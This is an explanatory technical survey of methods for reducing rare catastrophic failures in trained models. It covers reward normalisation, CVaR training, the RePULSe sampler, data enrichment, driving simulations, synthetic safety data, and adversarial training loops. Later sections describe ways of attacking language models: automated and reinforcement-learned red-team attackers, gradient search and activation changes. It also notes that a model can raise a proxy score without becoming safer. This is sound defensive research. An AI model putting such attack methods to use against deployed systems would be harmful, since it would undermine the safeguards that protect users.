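Even when a failure appears in the sample, its severity may not affect training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, generates a group of G outputs for each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the output's *advantage*, which replaces r(s) − b in the policy gradient.

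Suppose one output in the group is a catastrophe with reward −C and the rest have reward 0. Then:

- average reward: −C/G
- standard deviation: C√(G − 1)/G
- advantage of the failure: (−C + C/G) ÷ (C√(G − 1)/G) = −√(G − 1)
- advantage of each other output: (C/G) ÷ (C√(G − 1)/G) = 1/√(G − 1)

The penalty C cancels out, so in a group of 16 outputs with one failure, the failure gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets 0.26, whether C is ten or ten million. The advantages would be the same if the one bad output had only contained a spelling mistake with a penalty of 0.1.

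In a group of G outputs, no output's advantage can go below −√(G − 1), even if the harmless outputs get different rewards. For a catastrophe to count 10,000 times as much as an output one standard deviation below average, the group would need about 100 million outputs. Normalising over a whole batch allows a larger negative advantage, but its size is still limited to about 32 for a batch of 1,000.

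A very large C also shrinks the differences in advantage between the other outputs in the group. With G = 16, C = 1,000 and one failed output, the standard deviation is about 242, so a one-point difference in reward between two acceptable answers becomes a difference of 0.004 in advantage. If no output fails and all have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. At a failure rate of one in a million, only about one group of 16 in 62,500 contains a failure.

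A developer can preserve the size of the penalty by subtracting an average from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Zhao and colleagues used, subtracts the average reward of the other outputs. If one of G outputs fails and scores −C while the others score 0, the failure gets −C after the subtraction and each other output gets C/(G − 1). The model still has to produce the failure before training can penalise it.

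*Reward clipping* removes the size of the penalty more directly. DeepMind's early Atari agents replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that the same settings would work for games with very different scores. Under that rule, a catastrophe with a penalty of 10,000 counts the same as the smallest loss. A looser limit still treats all penalties beyond it as equal.

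### Training on the worst outcomes

Instead of adjusting the penalty, a developer can change what training optimises. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst fraction of cases. If R is the total reward of an episode and q is the level that the worst fraction α falls at or below, the training objective is to maximise

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ q].

The choice of α determines whether CVaR changes the priorities. The model from the first section makes an ordinary error, with a loss of 1, on 5% of uses and fails catastrophically, with a loss of 10,000, once in a million uses. With α = 10%, both faults lie entirely within the tail, so their relative importance is the same as in the plain average. With α = 1%, CVaR is about −2, and half of that comes from the catastrophe. Removing the catastrophe improves CVaR to −1, but cutting ordinary errors from 5% to 4% improves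 nothing, because they still fill the rest of the worst 1%.

CVaR does not make failures easier to find. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the usual method samples a batch of N episodes and updates the policy only on the worst αN. Since α is typically between 1% and 5%, the method discards 95% to 99% of the batch. Each remaining episode is weighted by (R − q)/(αN), so its effect on the update depends on how far its reward R lies below q.

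In the example, a batch of 1,000 contains about 50 ordinary errors, and the worst ten episodes are usually all ordinary errors with a reward of −1. Then q is also −1, so every weight is zero and the policy does not change. Only about one batch in a thousand contains a catastrophe, which then gets a hundred times its usual weight, much as it would with a large importance weight.

Greenberg and colleagues call such a flat stretch of equal bad outcomes a *tail barrier*, and show that it can stop learning. In their maze, the short route to the goal passes through a zone where a guard is present 20% of the time and deducts 32 points on average. The short route has the best average reward, but the longer route has the best CVaR. Early in training, 90% of episodes reach neither the goal nor the guard, and all of these score equally badly. The worst 5% therefore never include a successful trip along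 the long route for the agent to learn from. With batches of 400 and a barrier covering 25% of episodes, the chance of escaping within a million steps is below one in ten million by their bound.

One method starts by training on all episodes (α = 1) and gradually lowers α. It also samples dangerous conditions more often, for example by making a guard more likely in a simulated maze. If training could sample directly from the worst fraction α, the variance of the gradient would fall by at least a factor of 1/α, enough to make up for the discarded episodes. In three simulated tasks, the method learned faster than standard CVaR training and achieved both a better average and a better CVaR. The developer must know which conditions to control, which is easier for a maze than for a language model. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024)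 instead combines an ordinary policy with an adjustable one, on the grounds that an agent often needs caution in only some situations.

### Risk-averse language models

Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A reward model, trained on people's preferences, scores each output, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce outputs that score higher. A *KL penalty* discourages the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

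Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied CVaR to this process in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. Training uses the full batch at first, then gradually narrows to the lowest-reward outputs. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and tested it on the most negative openings. The average sentiment score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 for ordinary RLHF, although the standard deviations over three training runs were 0.51 and 0.37. On two sets of toxic prompts, where higher scores mean less toxic text, the scores rose from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83, with much less variation between runs.

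However, the text became slightly less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a reference text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on the reviews. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward further, from 1.57 to 1.76, and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Both values of α cover a broad tail of the outputs. Because the method picks the worst outputs across all prompts in a batch, it concentrates on hard prompts and may miss a rare bad answer to an easy one.

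A more recent version applies CVaR to the range of possible answers to each prompt. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model that takes α as an input, so that the user can choose how cautious it should be. They used an equivalent form of CVaR:

CVaR_α(R) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[max(η − R, 0)] }.

Here η is a cut-off that a second network learns to predict for each prompt and value of α. With α = 10%, each output above the cut-off raises it by one unit and each output below lowers it by nine, so it settles where 10% of outputs lie below it. Outputs below the cut-off incur an extra penalty that grows with how far below it they are. This method uses every sample, and it outperformed selecting the worst outputs in most of the reported comparisons.

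Liu and colleagues trained the model at α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at values in between. The table gives average scores (higher is better) over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of outputs for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. The fixed models use the method of Chaudhary and colleagues.

| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Review sentiment, worst 20% | Review sentiment, worst 80% |
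|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Fixed, trained at the tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The cautious model was better on harmlessness even over the worst 80%. On reviews, caution improved the worst outputs but lowered the broader average from 0.89 to 0.79, though this drop is uncertain because the standard deviations were around 0.25. The adjustable model came close to the separately trained ones with about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time.

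The smallest α in training was still 10%. A one-in-a-million failure makes up only one hundred-thousandth of that tail, so the results say little about catastrophes. Setting α to one in a million would not be practical either: nearly every sample would push the cut-off up by one unit, and a rare failure would push it down by 999,999. Liu and colleagues also note that there is no accepted procedure for choosing α. (Another use of tail training is to make a model's failures easier to forecast, as in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.)

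### Sampling bad outputs on purpose

Zhao and colleagues addressed the sampling problem directly. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce the first model's bad outputs, then makes the first model less likely to produce them.

The method begins with a *target distribution*, which describes the outputs that training should concentrate on:

σ(s) ∝ p(s) · e^(−βr(s)).

The factor p(s) favours outputs the model might really produce, and the second factor favours low rewards. Suppose a model produces a bad output with a reward of −5 one time in a million, and otherwise produces outputs with a reward of 5. The bad output makes up about 2% of the target distribution when β = 1 and 99.8% when β = 2.

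Sampling directly from the target is generally impossible, so the second model, q, called the *proposal distribution*, learns to approximate it. At each step, q generates several outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and each receives an importance weight proportional to σ(s)/q(s). The weighted outputs are used to train both q and the main model. Zhao and colleagues trained q with a loss that penalises it for missing any part of the target, because they wanted it to cover many kinds of bad output and not just repeat the easiest one. The target changes as the main model changes, so q has to be updated to match it.

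The main model's update then has two parts:

average over its own outputs of (r(s) − b) · ∇ log p(s), minus κ × average over the target of ∇ log p(s).

The first part is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second makes the bad outputs less likely, and κ sets its strength. Zhao and colleagues found that κ values between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best, because larger values reduced average reward too much.

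The two-output example shows why this could make such a difference. If q always finds the failure, the second part lowers the failure's log-odds by about ηκ at every step, however rare the failure has become, so the failure rate falls exponentially, roughly as p₀e^(−ηκt). With ηκ = 0.1, reducing the rate from 10% to one in a million takes about 115 steps instead of a million. A real network cannot change one output so independently of the others, and q will not always find the failure.

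Zhao and colleagues also tried applying ordinary policy gradients to the bad outputs, using the average reward of those outputs as the baseline. This worked badly because some bad outputs scored above the average, and training made them more likely.

Their ablation replaced q with the main model. In theory this has the same average gradient as the full method, and for a single prompt it amounts to ordinary training with an extra penalty on low rewards. But the main model rarely produces the outputs that the penalty is meant for. Comparing the ablation with the full method therefore tests whether deliberate sampling achieves something that a larger penalty does not.

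### Experiments with RePULSe

The first experiment was small enough for Zhao and colleagues to calculate the failure rate exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward model. They counted an output as bad if it contained any token from a short list of mostly swear words. To get the total probability of a bad output, they added the probability of a bad first token to that of a bad second token after each of the roughly 50,000 possible first tokens.

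Ordinary methods quickly reduced the probability of a bad output, then made little further progress. With RePULSe, the probability kept falling and ended much lower, at nearly the same average reward. However, average reward is a poor measure of usefulness here, because without a KL penalty the trained model typically wrote phrases such as "member member". With a strong KL penalty, the outputs were more varied, and RePULSe still reached lower failure rates than training on a transformed reward at a similar average return.

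The larger experiments used two instruction-following models, SmolLM with 135 million parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The 20,000 training prompts were a mix of ordinary and harmful requests. SmolLM wrote up to 20 tokens and Llama up to 100. Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if its reward was below −5 for SmolLM or −7 for Llama, because most outputs with rewards at these cut-offs were egregiously bad. They did ten runs per setting with SmolLM and five with Llama, and tested each SmolLM run on 50,000 outputs and each Llama run on 10,000.

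RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and the rate of bad outputs than ordinary training, transformed rewards or the ablation. With SmolLM, the advantage appeared at the lower failure rates. RePULSe did better even though it made only half as many updates to the main model, because generating outputs from two models takes about twice the computation. With equal numbers of updates, its lead was larger. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with adversarial text added to the prompt, though that test covered only ten prompts.

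The failures in these experiments were much more common than one in a million, probably nearer one in ten thousand for SmolLM and a few in a thousand for Llama. These estimates come from the CVaR comparison, in which Zhao and colleagues used the worst 0.01% of outputs for SmolLM and the worst 0.3% for Llama so that the rewards would be about as low as those of the outputs they had counted as bad. Their test of 10,000 outputs was also too small to detect a one-in-a-million failure.

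Much rarer failures would also be harder for q to learn. It starts as a copy of a model that almost never fails, and it has little to learn from if none of its early outputs is bad. Zhao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as starting models become better trained. The extra computation may also not be worthwhile early in training. With weaker KL penalties, where the models were further from their final performance, RePULSe did much worse than ordinary methods that had made twice as many updates. Finally, q is trained to behave badly, so the developer of a capable system would have to keep q secure.

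### Failures that the reward model misses

All these methods depend on the reward model giving failures a low score. If it gives a harmful output a high reward, CVaR excludes the output from the tail, and RePULSe gives it no more weight than a good answer with the same probability. The ordinary part of the update may then make the harmful output more likely.

The reward model can also focus training on the wrong outputs. On harmful requests, the proposal model in the RePULSe experiments learned to give harmful answers, but on ordinary requests it tended to produce nonsense, which also scores badly. When asked about the health benefits of drinking water, it listed metals including cadmium, lead and mercury. Reducing nonsense is useful but does little to prevent catastrophes.

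Zhao and colleagues used the same reward model to train the larger models and to count their bad outputs, so the counts could not include bad outputs that the reward model failed to recognise. Liu and colleagues added a partial check by asking a separate language model, Gemma 4, to judge safety. In its judgements, their adjustable model was about equal to the separately trained ones, winning slightly less than half the time in most comparisons. They still recommend human evaluation, because a model can learn to raise a proxy score without becoming safer.

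A better sampler cannot make up for a reward model that fails to recognise some catastrophes. If catastrophes occur once in a million uses and training eliminates the 90% that the reward model recognises, the remaining failure rate is one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the target of 10⁻⁹ from the first section.

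## Collecting more examples of the rare case

Weights and penalties act only on failures that appear in the training data, so a developer with too few examples must find or make more. The developer can filter existing data, pick out cases the current model gets wrong, gather incidents from deployment, or write and simulate cases that have not happened yet.

Much of the evidence comes from automated driving, where the shortage is severe. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, write that the imbalance in safety-critical perception tasks often exceeds a million to one, but existing rebalancing methods usually work only for ratios below a thousand to one.

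### What a filter saves and what it misses

Suppose a developer has a million unlabelled outputs, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. If people label outputs at random, they have to label about 1,000 to find each harmful one. Now suppose a rough filter, such as a keyword list or a small classifier, flags 16,000 outputs, of which 800 (5%) are harmful. If people label only the flagged outputs, they find a harmful one about every 20 labels, so collecting 100 harmful examples takes about 2,000 labels instead of 100,000.

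The other 200 harmful outputs are among the 984,000 that the filter did not flag. Only about 0.02% of the unflagged outputs are harmful, so finding one by random sampling takes about 4,900 labels on average. A model trained only on flagged outputs may never learn to recognise the harms that the filter misses, and labelling more flagged outputs will not help.

Waymo, the driverless car company, used a filter of this sort to search 6,391,012 miles of its driving logs for unusual situations, such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and furniture on the road (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WOD-E2E*). Hand-written rules and a multimodal language model picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total, and reviewers kept 30% of those. The reviewers therefore checked just over three miles for each mile they kept, compared with up to 3,100 without the filter.

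The final share, 0.03%, leaves out any unusual situation that the filter missed, and it measures how unusual the driving was, not how dangerous it was. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a limit on how much driving time is safety-critical, but the count doesn't support that claim.

People can also use a classifier to choose which examples to label next, a method called *active learning*. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), which describes OpenAI's content moderation system, compared this with random selection. Active learning made undesired content 10 to 22 times more common among the selected examples, depending on the category. In the rarest category, the share rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, so finding one positive example took about 150 labels instead of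 about 3,300. Active learning also improved the classifier more than random selection did in every category.

Each label may take more work. *Transfer and Active Learning for Dissonance Detection* (2023) compared five ways of selecting texts that express conflicting beliefs. Choosing the texts that the model rated most likely to belong to the rare class worked best, but annotators found these the hardest to label. If each label takes twice as long, the fiftyfold saving in the example above becomes twenty-five-fold.

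### Mining the cases a model gets wrong

A filter for harm can return many cases that the model already handles well. *Hard-case mining* instead selects cases where the model is uncertain or wrong. Uncertain cases are easy to find because their scores are near the threshold, but selecting only these cases misses confident mistakes, such as a harmful output that the classifier scores at 0.0001.

Finding errors directly requires a way to check the outcome, such as a driving simulator. *RefineDrive* (2026) reruns a trained driving model on its training scenarios and collects every at-fault collision and every departure from the drivable area.

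Rerunning millions of scenarios takes a lot of computation. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts whether a planner, the software that chooses a car's path, would crash or nearly crash in a simulation of a recorded drive. The researchers trained it on 5,600 positive and 80,000 negative examples from several Waymo planners, then used it to rank more than five million ten-second recordings by difficulty.

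A new planner trained on all the recordings collided in 1.46% of test drives. Training on a random tenth of the data gave almost the same rate, 1.50%, while the hardest tenth gave 1.23% and the easiest tenth 4.15%. Most ordinary recordings seem to add little, which is plausible because no other road user is moving in about half of them.

However, planners trained mainly on hard recordings did no better than the baseline on easy ones, and sometimes worse. Planners that started with the natural mix and gradually shifted towards harder recordings had the lowest overall failure rate, 2.92%, compared with 3.33% for those trained on all the data. Li and colleagues used the opposite order in their translation experiments, but they wanted to protect average performance on common languages.

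In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used the same difficulty model to compare training sets. They trained some planners only to imitate recorded driving, and others with added penalties for coming too close to other vehicles or the road edge. A planner fails if it collides or leaves the road during a ten-second test. Route progress is the distance a planner covers relative to the recorded driver.

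| Training data | Imitation: failures, hardest 1% of tests | Imitation: failures, all tests | With penalties: failures, hardest 1% of tests | With penalties: failures, all tests | With penalties: route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.74% | 4.35% | 3.72% | 3.35% | 95% |
| Hardest 10% | 5.79% | 3.64% | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |
| Hardest 1% | 7.66% | 6.85% | 3.61% | 3.38% | 75% |

Training on the hardest 10% worked best, and narrowing to the hardest 1% lost much of the gain. Route progress also dropped, so some of the added safety may come from driving shorter distances, although progress at 1% varied widely between runs. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety.

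These results conflict with a simple reading of a theorem by Liu and Feng. They proved that if events occur once in a million examples, using only those events can reduce the variance of the gradient by a factor of at least a million. The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. That is reasonable for their application, training simulated vehicles to cause accidents in safety tests, but not for a planner that learns to follow a route and stay in its lane from ordinary driving.

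### Getting an unbiased rate from enriched data

Enriched data makes failures look more common than they are. To correct for this, the developer can divide the data into separate groups, called *strata*, label a random sample from each, and record every example's probability of selection. If πᵢ is that probability for example i, and N is the total number of examples, then

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of 1/πᵢ over the harmful examples found.

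In the filter example, the developer might label:

- 2,000 of the 16,000 flagged outputs (π = 0.125), and find 100 harmful ones. Each represents 8 outputs, which makes 800.
- 9,840 of the 984,000 unflagged outputs (π = 0.01), and find 2 harmful ones. Each represents 100 outputs, which makes 200.

The estimate is 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%, which is correct. Without the correction, it would be 102 out of 11,840, or 0.86%. Its standard error is about 0.016 percentage points, which a random sample would need nearly 40,000 labels to match. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged outputs. The sample has about a 14% chance of containing none that are harmful, which would lower the estimate to about 0.08%.

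The random sample of unflagged outputs yields few positives for training, but without it no correction could recover the harms that the filter missed.

Developers need to record selection probabilities at the time of selection, because retraining the filter changes them. If an output can enter the dataset by two independent routes, with probabilities a and b, its total probability of entering is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). For example, a flagged output with a 12.5% chance of selection and a 1% chance of entering through a random audit has a total probability of about 13.4%.

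The same records provide the importance weights for training. In one set of experiments, Bronstein and colleagues divided their recordings into N equal groups by difficulty. They sampled more often from groups with a high loss, but kept a small probability of sampling groups that had not come up recently. They multiplied the loss on each recording by 1/(Nq), where q was its group's sampling probability.

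### Incidents and near misses

Deployment produces failures that nobody thought to filter for, but the harm may already have happened. For catastrophes, developers need to collect near misses, such as the moments when a safety driver takes control. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, TakeVLA, that repeatedly updates a driving model using such takeovers. Tesla has proposed a "shadow mode", which compares the human driver's actions with those the software would have chosen, but Liu and Feng note that the literature gives no details of how it works.

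A deployed system can still fail on a hazard even if its developers collected examples of it in advance. Construction zones were among the categories in Waymo's search for unusual driving. In June 2026 Waymo nevertheless recalled 3,871 robotaxis because some might enter closed construction zones on high-speed roads and keep driving fast, according to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese trade column. The column points out that a car might enter a closure because it does not recognise the signs, or because it wrongly gives priority to avoiding another risk. Developers need to know which happened before they can choose useful training examples.

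The probability that a failure appears in an incident report is usually unknown, because someone has to notice the failure and report it. Incident reports are valuable for training, but a rise in their number may only mean that people are reporting a larger share of failures.

### Simulated driving scenarios

Simulation can supply dangerous situations that no car has recorded. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) rebuilt 53 ordinary recordings as editable 3D scenes. They moved one vehicle onto a collision course with the car and computed a path that would avoid the collision by swerving or braking. This path served as the correct answer in training. Of 1,060 attempts, 979 produced a feasible collision course. They selected 259 of these for variety, and 188 passed quality checks. Each accepted scenario took about 20 minutes of processing on average.

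They trained two existing planners, SparseDrive and UniAD, on 100 of these scenarios mixed with 100 ordinary scenes. They then tested both in NeuroNCAP, a separate simulator of near-collisions in which the planner's decisions affect what happens next. The collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2% for SparseDrive, but only from 66.7% to 65.2% for UniAD.

In an easier test, where UniAD only had to propose a path on new scenarios from the same generator, its collision rate three seconds ahead had fallen from 9.64% to 3.63%. A developer who ran only that test would have concluded that the training worked.

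SparseDrive's result may also be somewhat inflated, because Theocharous and colleagues chose the training checkpoint that performed best in interactive simulation. In ordinary driving, its average error after three seconds also rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres.

Seyam and colleagues compared several kinds of simulated scenes, with 50 scenes of each kind and three training runs. Scripted scenes, with a stationary or oncoming vehicle in the car's path, reduced SparseDrive's collision rate from 28.0% to 17.9%. Scenes in which another vehicle passed close by without colliding reduced it to 19.1%. For the planner DiffusionDrive, the rate fell from 37.5% to 34.3% with scripted scenes but rose to 38.8% with close passes. Scenes aimed at each planner's own weaknesses helped both planners more, as the next section explains. The two studies report very different starting rates for SparseDrive, so their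 final rates are not comparable.

In 95.9% of its collisions, the planner DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle but failed to avoid it. Its training data therefore lacked examples of the right response more than examples of hazards. When Seyam and colleagues kept the scripted scenes but replaced the original escape paths with geometrically computed ones, the collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. Labelling every scene with hard braking gave a rate of 33.1%.

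Developers can also control the mix of simulated failures. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) converts real driving logs into collisions balanced across five types, so that the most common type does not dominate training. Because a balanced set does not reflect how often each type occurs, developers cannot use it to estimate a failure rate.

### Synthetic safety data for language models

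A language model can write thousands of harmful requests cheaply, but training another model to refuse them may also make it refuse harmless ones, a problem called *over-refusal*. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and new training data cuts the share of harmful requests the model answers from 2% to 1% but raises the share of harmless requests it refuses from 1% to 2%. Out of a million requests, the model would then answer 10 fewer harmful ones and refuse 9,990 more harmless ones.

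Developers therefore add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, and the wording of these requests affects how often models refuse them. *The Safety Operator* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for testing. Models almost never refused harmless prompts that stated a protective purpose, such as asking for security measures to prevent an attack. When the harmless prompts were ambiguous and shared sensitive words with their harmful partners, models refused about 18% to 20% of them, a rate similar to that on the original human-made benchmark. Testing only with prompts that stated a protective purpose would have missed these refusals.

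*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests what each kind of training data contributes to models that handle both images and text. It removes one component of the data at a time and keeps the rest of the set-up the same. One version leaves out harmless examples of the kind that models tend to over-refuse. Others leave out a whole area of harm to test whether safety learned in another area carries over. The paper compares the versions on both refusals of harmful requests and over-refusal.

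The effect of data diversity on safety can depend on the size of the model. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) fine-tuned models on text from people, from one language model or from several, then asked them harmful questions. Less diverse data increased the risk of harmful answers from a small Llama model, while more diverse data increased it for a 70-billion-parameter model. This was general training data, not data written to teach safety, but the reversal is a reason for developers to test a data mixture on a model of the size they will deploy.

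### How synthetic cases differ from real ones

If every harmful training example comes from a language model and every harmless one from real users, a classifier can separate them by writing style. It will then do very well on held-out synthetic examples but may miss harmful text written by people. To check for this, a developer can train a second classifier to distinguish real from synthetic examples that have the same label. If the second classifier succeeds, the safety classifier could be using the same clues. Generating harmless examples in the same way as harmful ones makes those clues less useful.

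Another check is to compare a model's behaviour on real cases and synthetic versions of them. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used language models to rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan, and an automatic moderation tool rated 184 of the rewrites as still harmful. Tests on these pairs found no significant differences in behaviour. But the rewrites deliberately stayed close to the originals in meaning, so this is little evidence about harmful posts that a model writes from scratch, which might cover a much narrower range.

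Simulated traffic has similar gaps. The dangerous road users in CriticalScenes are all vehicles, and Seyam and colleagues' scenes each have one threatening vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists in danger. A held-out test from the same generator omits the same cases, so a model can pass it without having learned anything about them.

Real failures are therefore especially valuable for testing, but developers may also need them to make synthetic ones. *M4World* (2026) adapted a driving simulator using a few real clips of trucks carrying trees, then generated more clips to train a detector. The detector found more of these trucks without getting worse on ordinary objects, but the test contained only 99 labelled examples, so each one changed the measured detection rate by about one percentage point. A developer with few real failures has to decide how to split them between training and testing.

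## Generating adversarial examples and retraining on them

A developer who has few real failures can also search for new ones. An *adversarial example* is an input found by searching for cases where the current model fails. *Adversarial training* means repeatedly finding such inputs and training the model on them. The search can target a particular model's weaknesses, which may be why scenes tailored to each planner helped more than scripted ones in Seyam and colleagues' driving simulations.

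### Training against the worst case

Instead of the average loss, adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst input that an adversary can find. For small changes to ordinary inputs, the objective is

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an ordinary input, y is its label, and S is the set of changes the adversary may make, such as altering each pixel of a photograph by at most 1%. The inner maximum represents the attack and the outer minimum the training.

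The maximum does not depend on how likely the altered input is to occur in deployment, so an input that would turn up once in a billion uses counts in full if the attack finds it. This addresses both problems from the first section, the low weight of rare inputs in the objective and their absence from the sample. But no attack can check every possible input, so in practice the model trains on the worst input found, which may be much milder than the worst possible one.

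A photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign after a tiny change to its pixels, so the label carries over. Most catastrophes call for a wider search. A story filter has to cope with any story, and a rewritten story may contain an injury that the original did not. The objective then becomes

min over θ of max over x of loss(θ, x, y*(x)),

where x can be any input and y*(x) is its correct label, which someone has to judge anew. Developers combine this with the ordinary average loss to preserve everyday performance.

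In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) analysed a game in which an attacker writes prompts to lower a language model's reward and the model, as defender, writes responses to raise it. Harmful responses earn less than 0, and a plain refusal earns exactly 0. They proved that at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, no prompt produces a negative reward. The defender can always refuse, so its average reward at equilibrium is at least 0. If any prompt still produced a negative reward, the attacker could gain by switching to it, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

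Real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium, and "harmful" here means whatever the reward model scores as harmful. If the defender's responses are random, the argument also limits only the average reward for each prompt, so it doesn't rule out rare failures. A prompt that leads to a catastrophic response with reward −1 once in a million times, and to responses with reward 0.5 otherwise, has an average reward of almost exactly 0.5.

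### The loop, and why labels need checking

In practice, developers approximate the worst case with a loop:

1. Attack the current model.
2. Check that each attack is valid, and judge the correct label or response.
3. Add the confirmed failures to a pool.
4. Retrain the model on examples from the pool mixed with ordinary ones.
5. Attack the retrained model, and repeat.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, ran this loop on classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to the pool, and the model then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of examples the model classifies correctly before an attack but incorrectly after it. On several tasks it fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought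 it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved.

Their attacks add a short string to a text, and they assumed that this leaves the correct label unchanged. The design of two tasks guaranteed this, and for the others they checked a random sample by hand. With freer attacks, labelling errors become a bigger problem, because a search for the model's errors also finds the labellers' errors. Suppose the model and the labellers each get 1% of cases wrong, independently. Half of the apparent failures are then labelling errors. Once training has cut the model's error rate to 0.1%, labelling errors make up about ten in eleven apparent failures. Requiring a second, independent label to agree reduces that to about one in eleven, but the reduction would be smaller in practice because labellers tend to find the same cases confusing.

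Automated attackers can also win by changing the meaning of the original request. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, only about 60% of its rewritten prompts kept the intent of the original. To prevent this, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had a judge compare each attack with the original request in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, and an attack that changed the meaning could never win.

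### Twenty rounds of human attacks

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of whether the loop helps over many rounds. The task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Crowd workers wrote 550 sentences per round about ten paragraphs, for 20 rounds, under three conditions. One group worked without a model. Another saw the predictions of a model that never changed and earned a bonus for fooling it. The third did the same with a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

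At least three other workers labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and the sentence was kept only if four of the five agreed. This removed about 37% of the sentences written against the changing model, compared with 30% of those written without a model.

For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results on about 1,000 test sentences that experts had written without a model. By round 20, the model trained on data from the changing-model group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but adding ordinary data no longer helped much by then, so buying more of it would not have closed the gap between the two models.

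The examples also helped a different, stronger model, which reached 83.1% accuracy when trained on ordinary data, 84.6% when trained on attacks on the fixed model and 85.8% when trained on attacks on the changing one. None of the three datasets gave an advantage on test sets about other material. The experiment used balanced data and had an error rate of around one in six, so it is better evidence about the value of repeated rounds than about rare catastrophes.

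### Sources of attacks

Attackers differ in what they cost, how varied their attacks are, and how the developer learns the correct answer.

| Source of attacks | Cost | Variety | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | High for every example | Wide, but few examples | People must judge each one |
| People with software that suggests changes | Less time per example | Wide, but influenced by the suggestions | People must judge each one |
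| Automatic paraphrasing | Low | New wording for the same content | Usually carries over, but needs checks |
| Language models trained by reinforcement learning | High to train, then low | Wide if the target keeps changing | Usually an automated judge |
| Gradient search | Much computation per example | Narrow, often unreadable text | Usually carries over |
| Changes to internal activations | Low | Not limited to real inputs | The developer has to assume it |

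Redwood Research gave its contractors a rewriting tool for their attacks on the story filter. Removing people from the loop altogether is an older idea. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one language model write test cases for another, because paying people limited both the number and the variety. (*Red-teaming* means attacking a system in order to find its faults.)

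Reinforcement learning makes such attackers stronger, but it needs some successes to learn from. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier methods never succeeded against the most advanced models, so their attackers received no reward. Training attackers against a mixture of weak and strong models helps, but may not be enough when the strong ones almost never fail.

Gradient search uses a model's gradients to choose changes to the input that push the model towards an error. It requires many queries and access to the model's internals, and the resulting attacks often transfer poorly to other models. Other methods change the *activations*, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, instead of the input. Howe and colleagues note that such methods find failures with less computation than gradient search.

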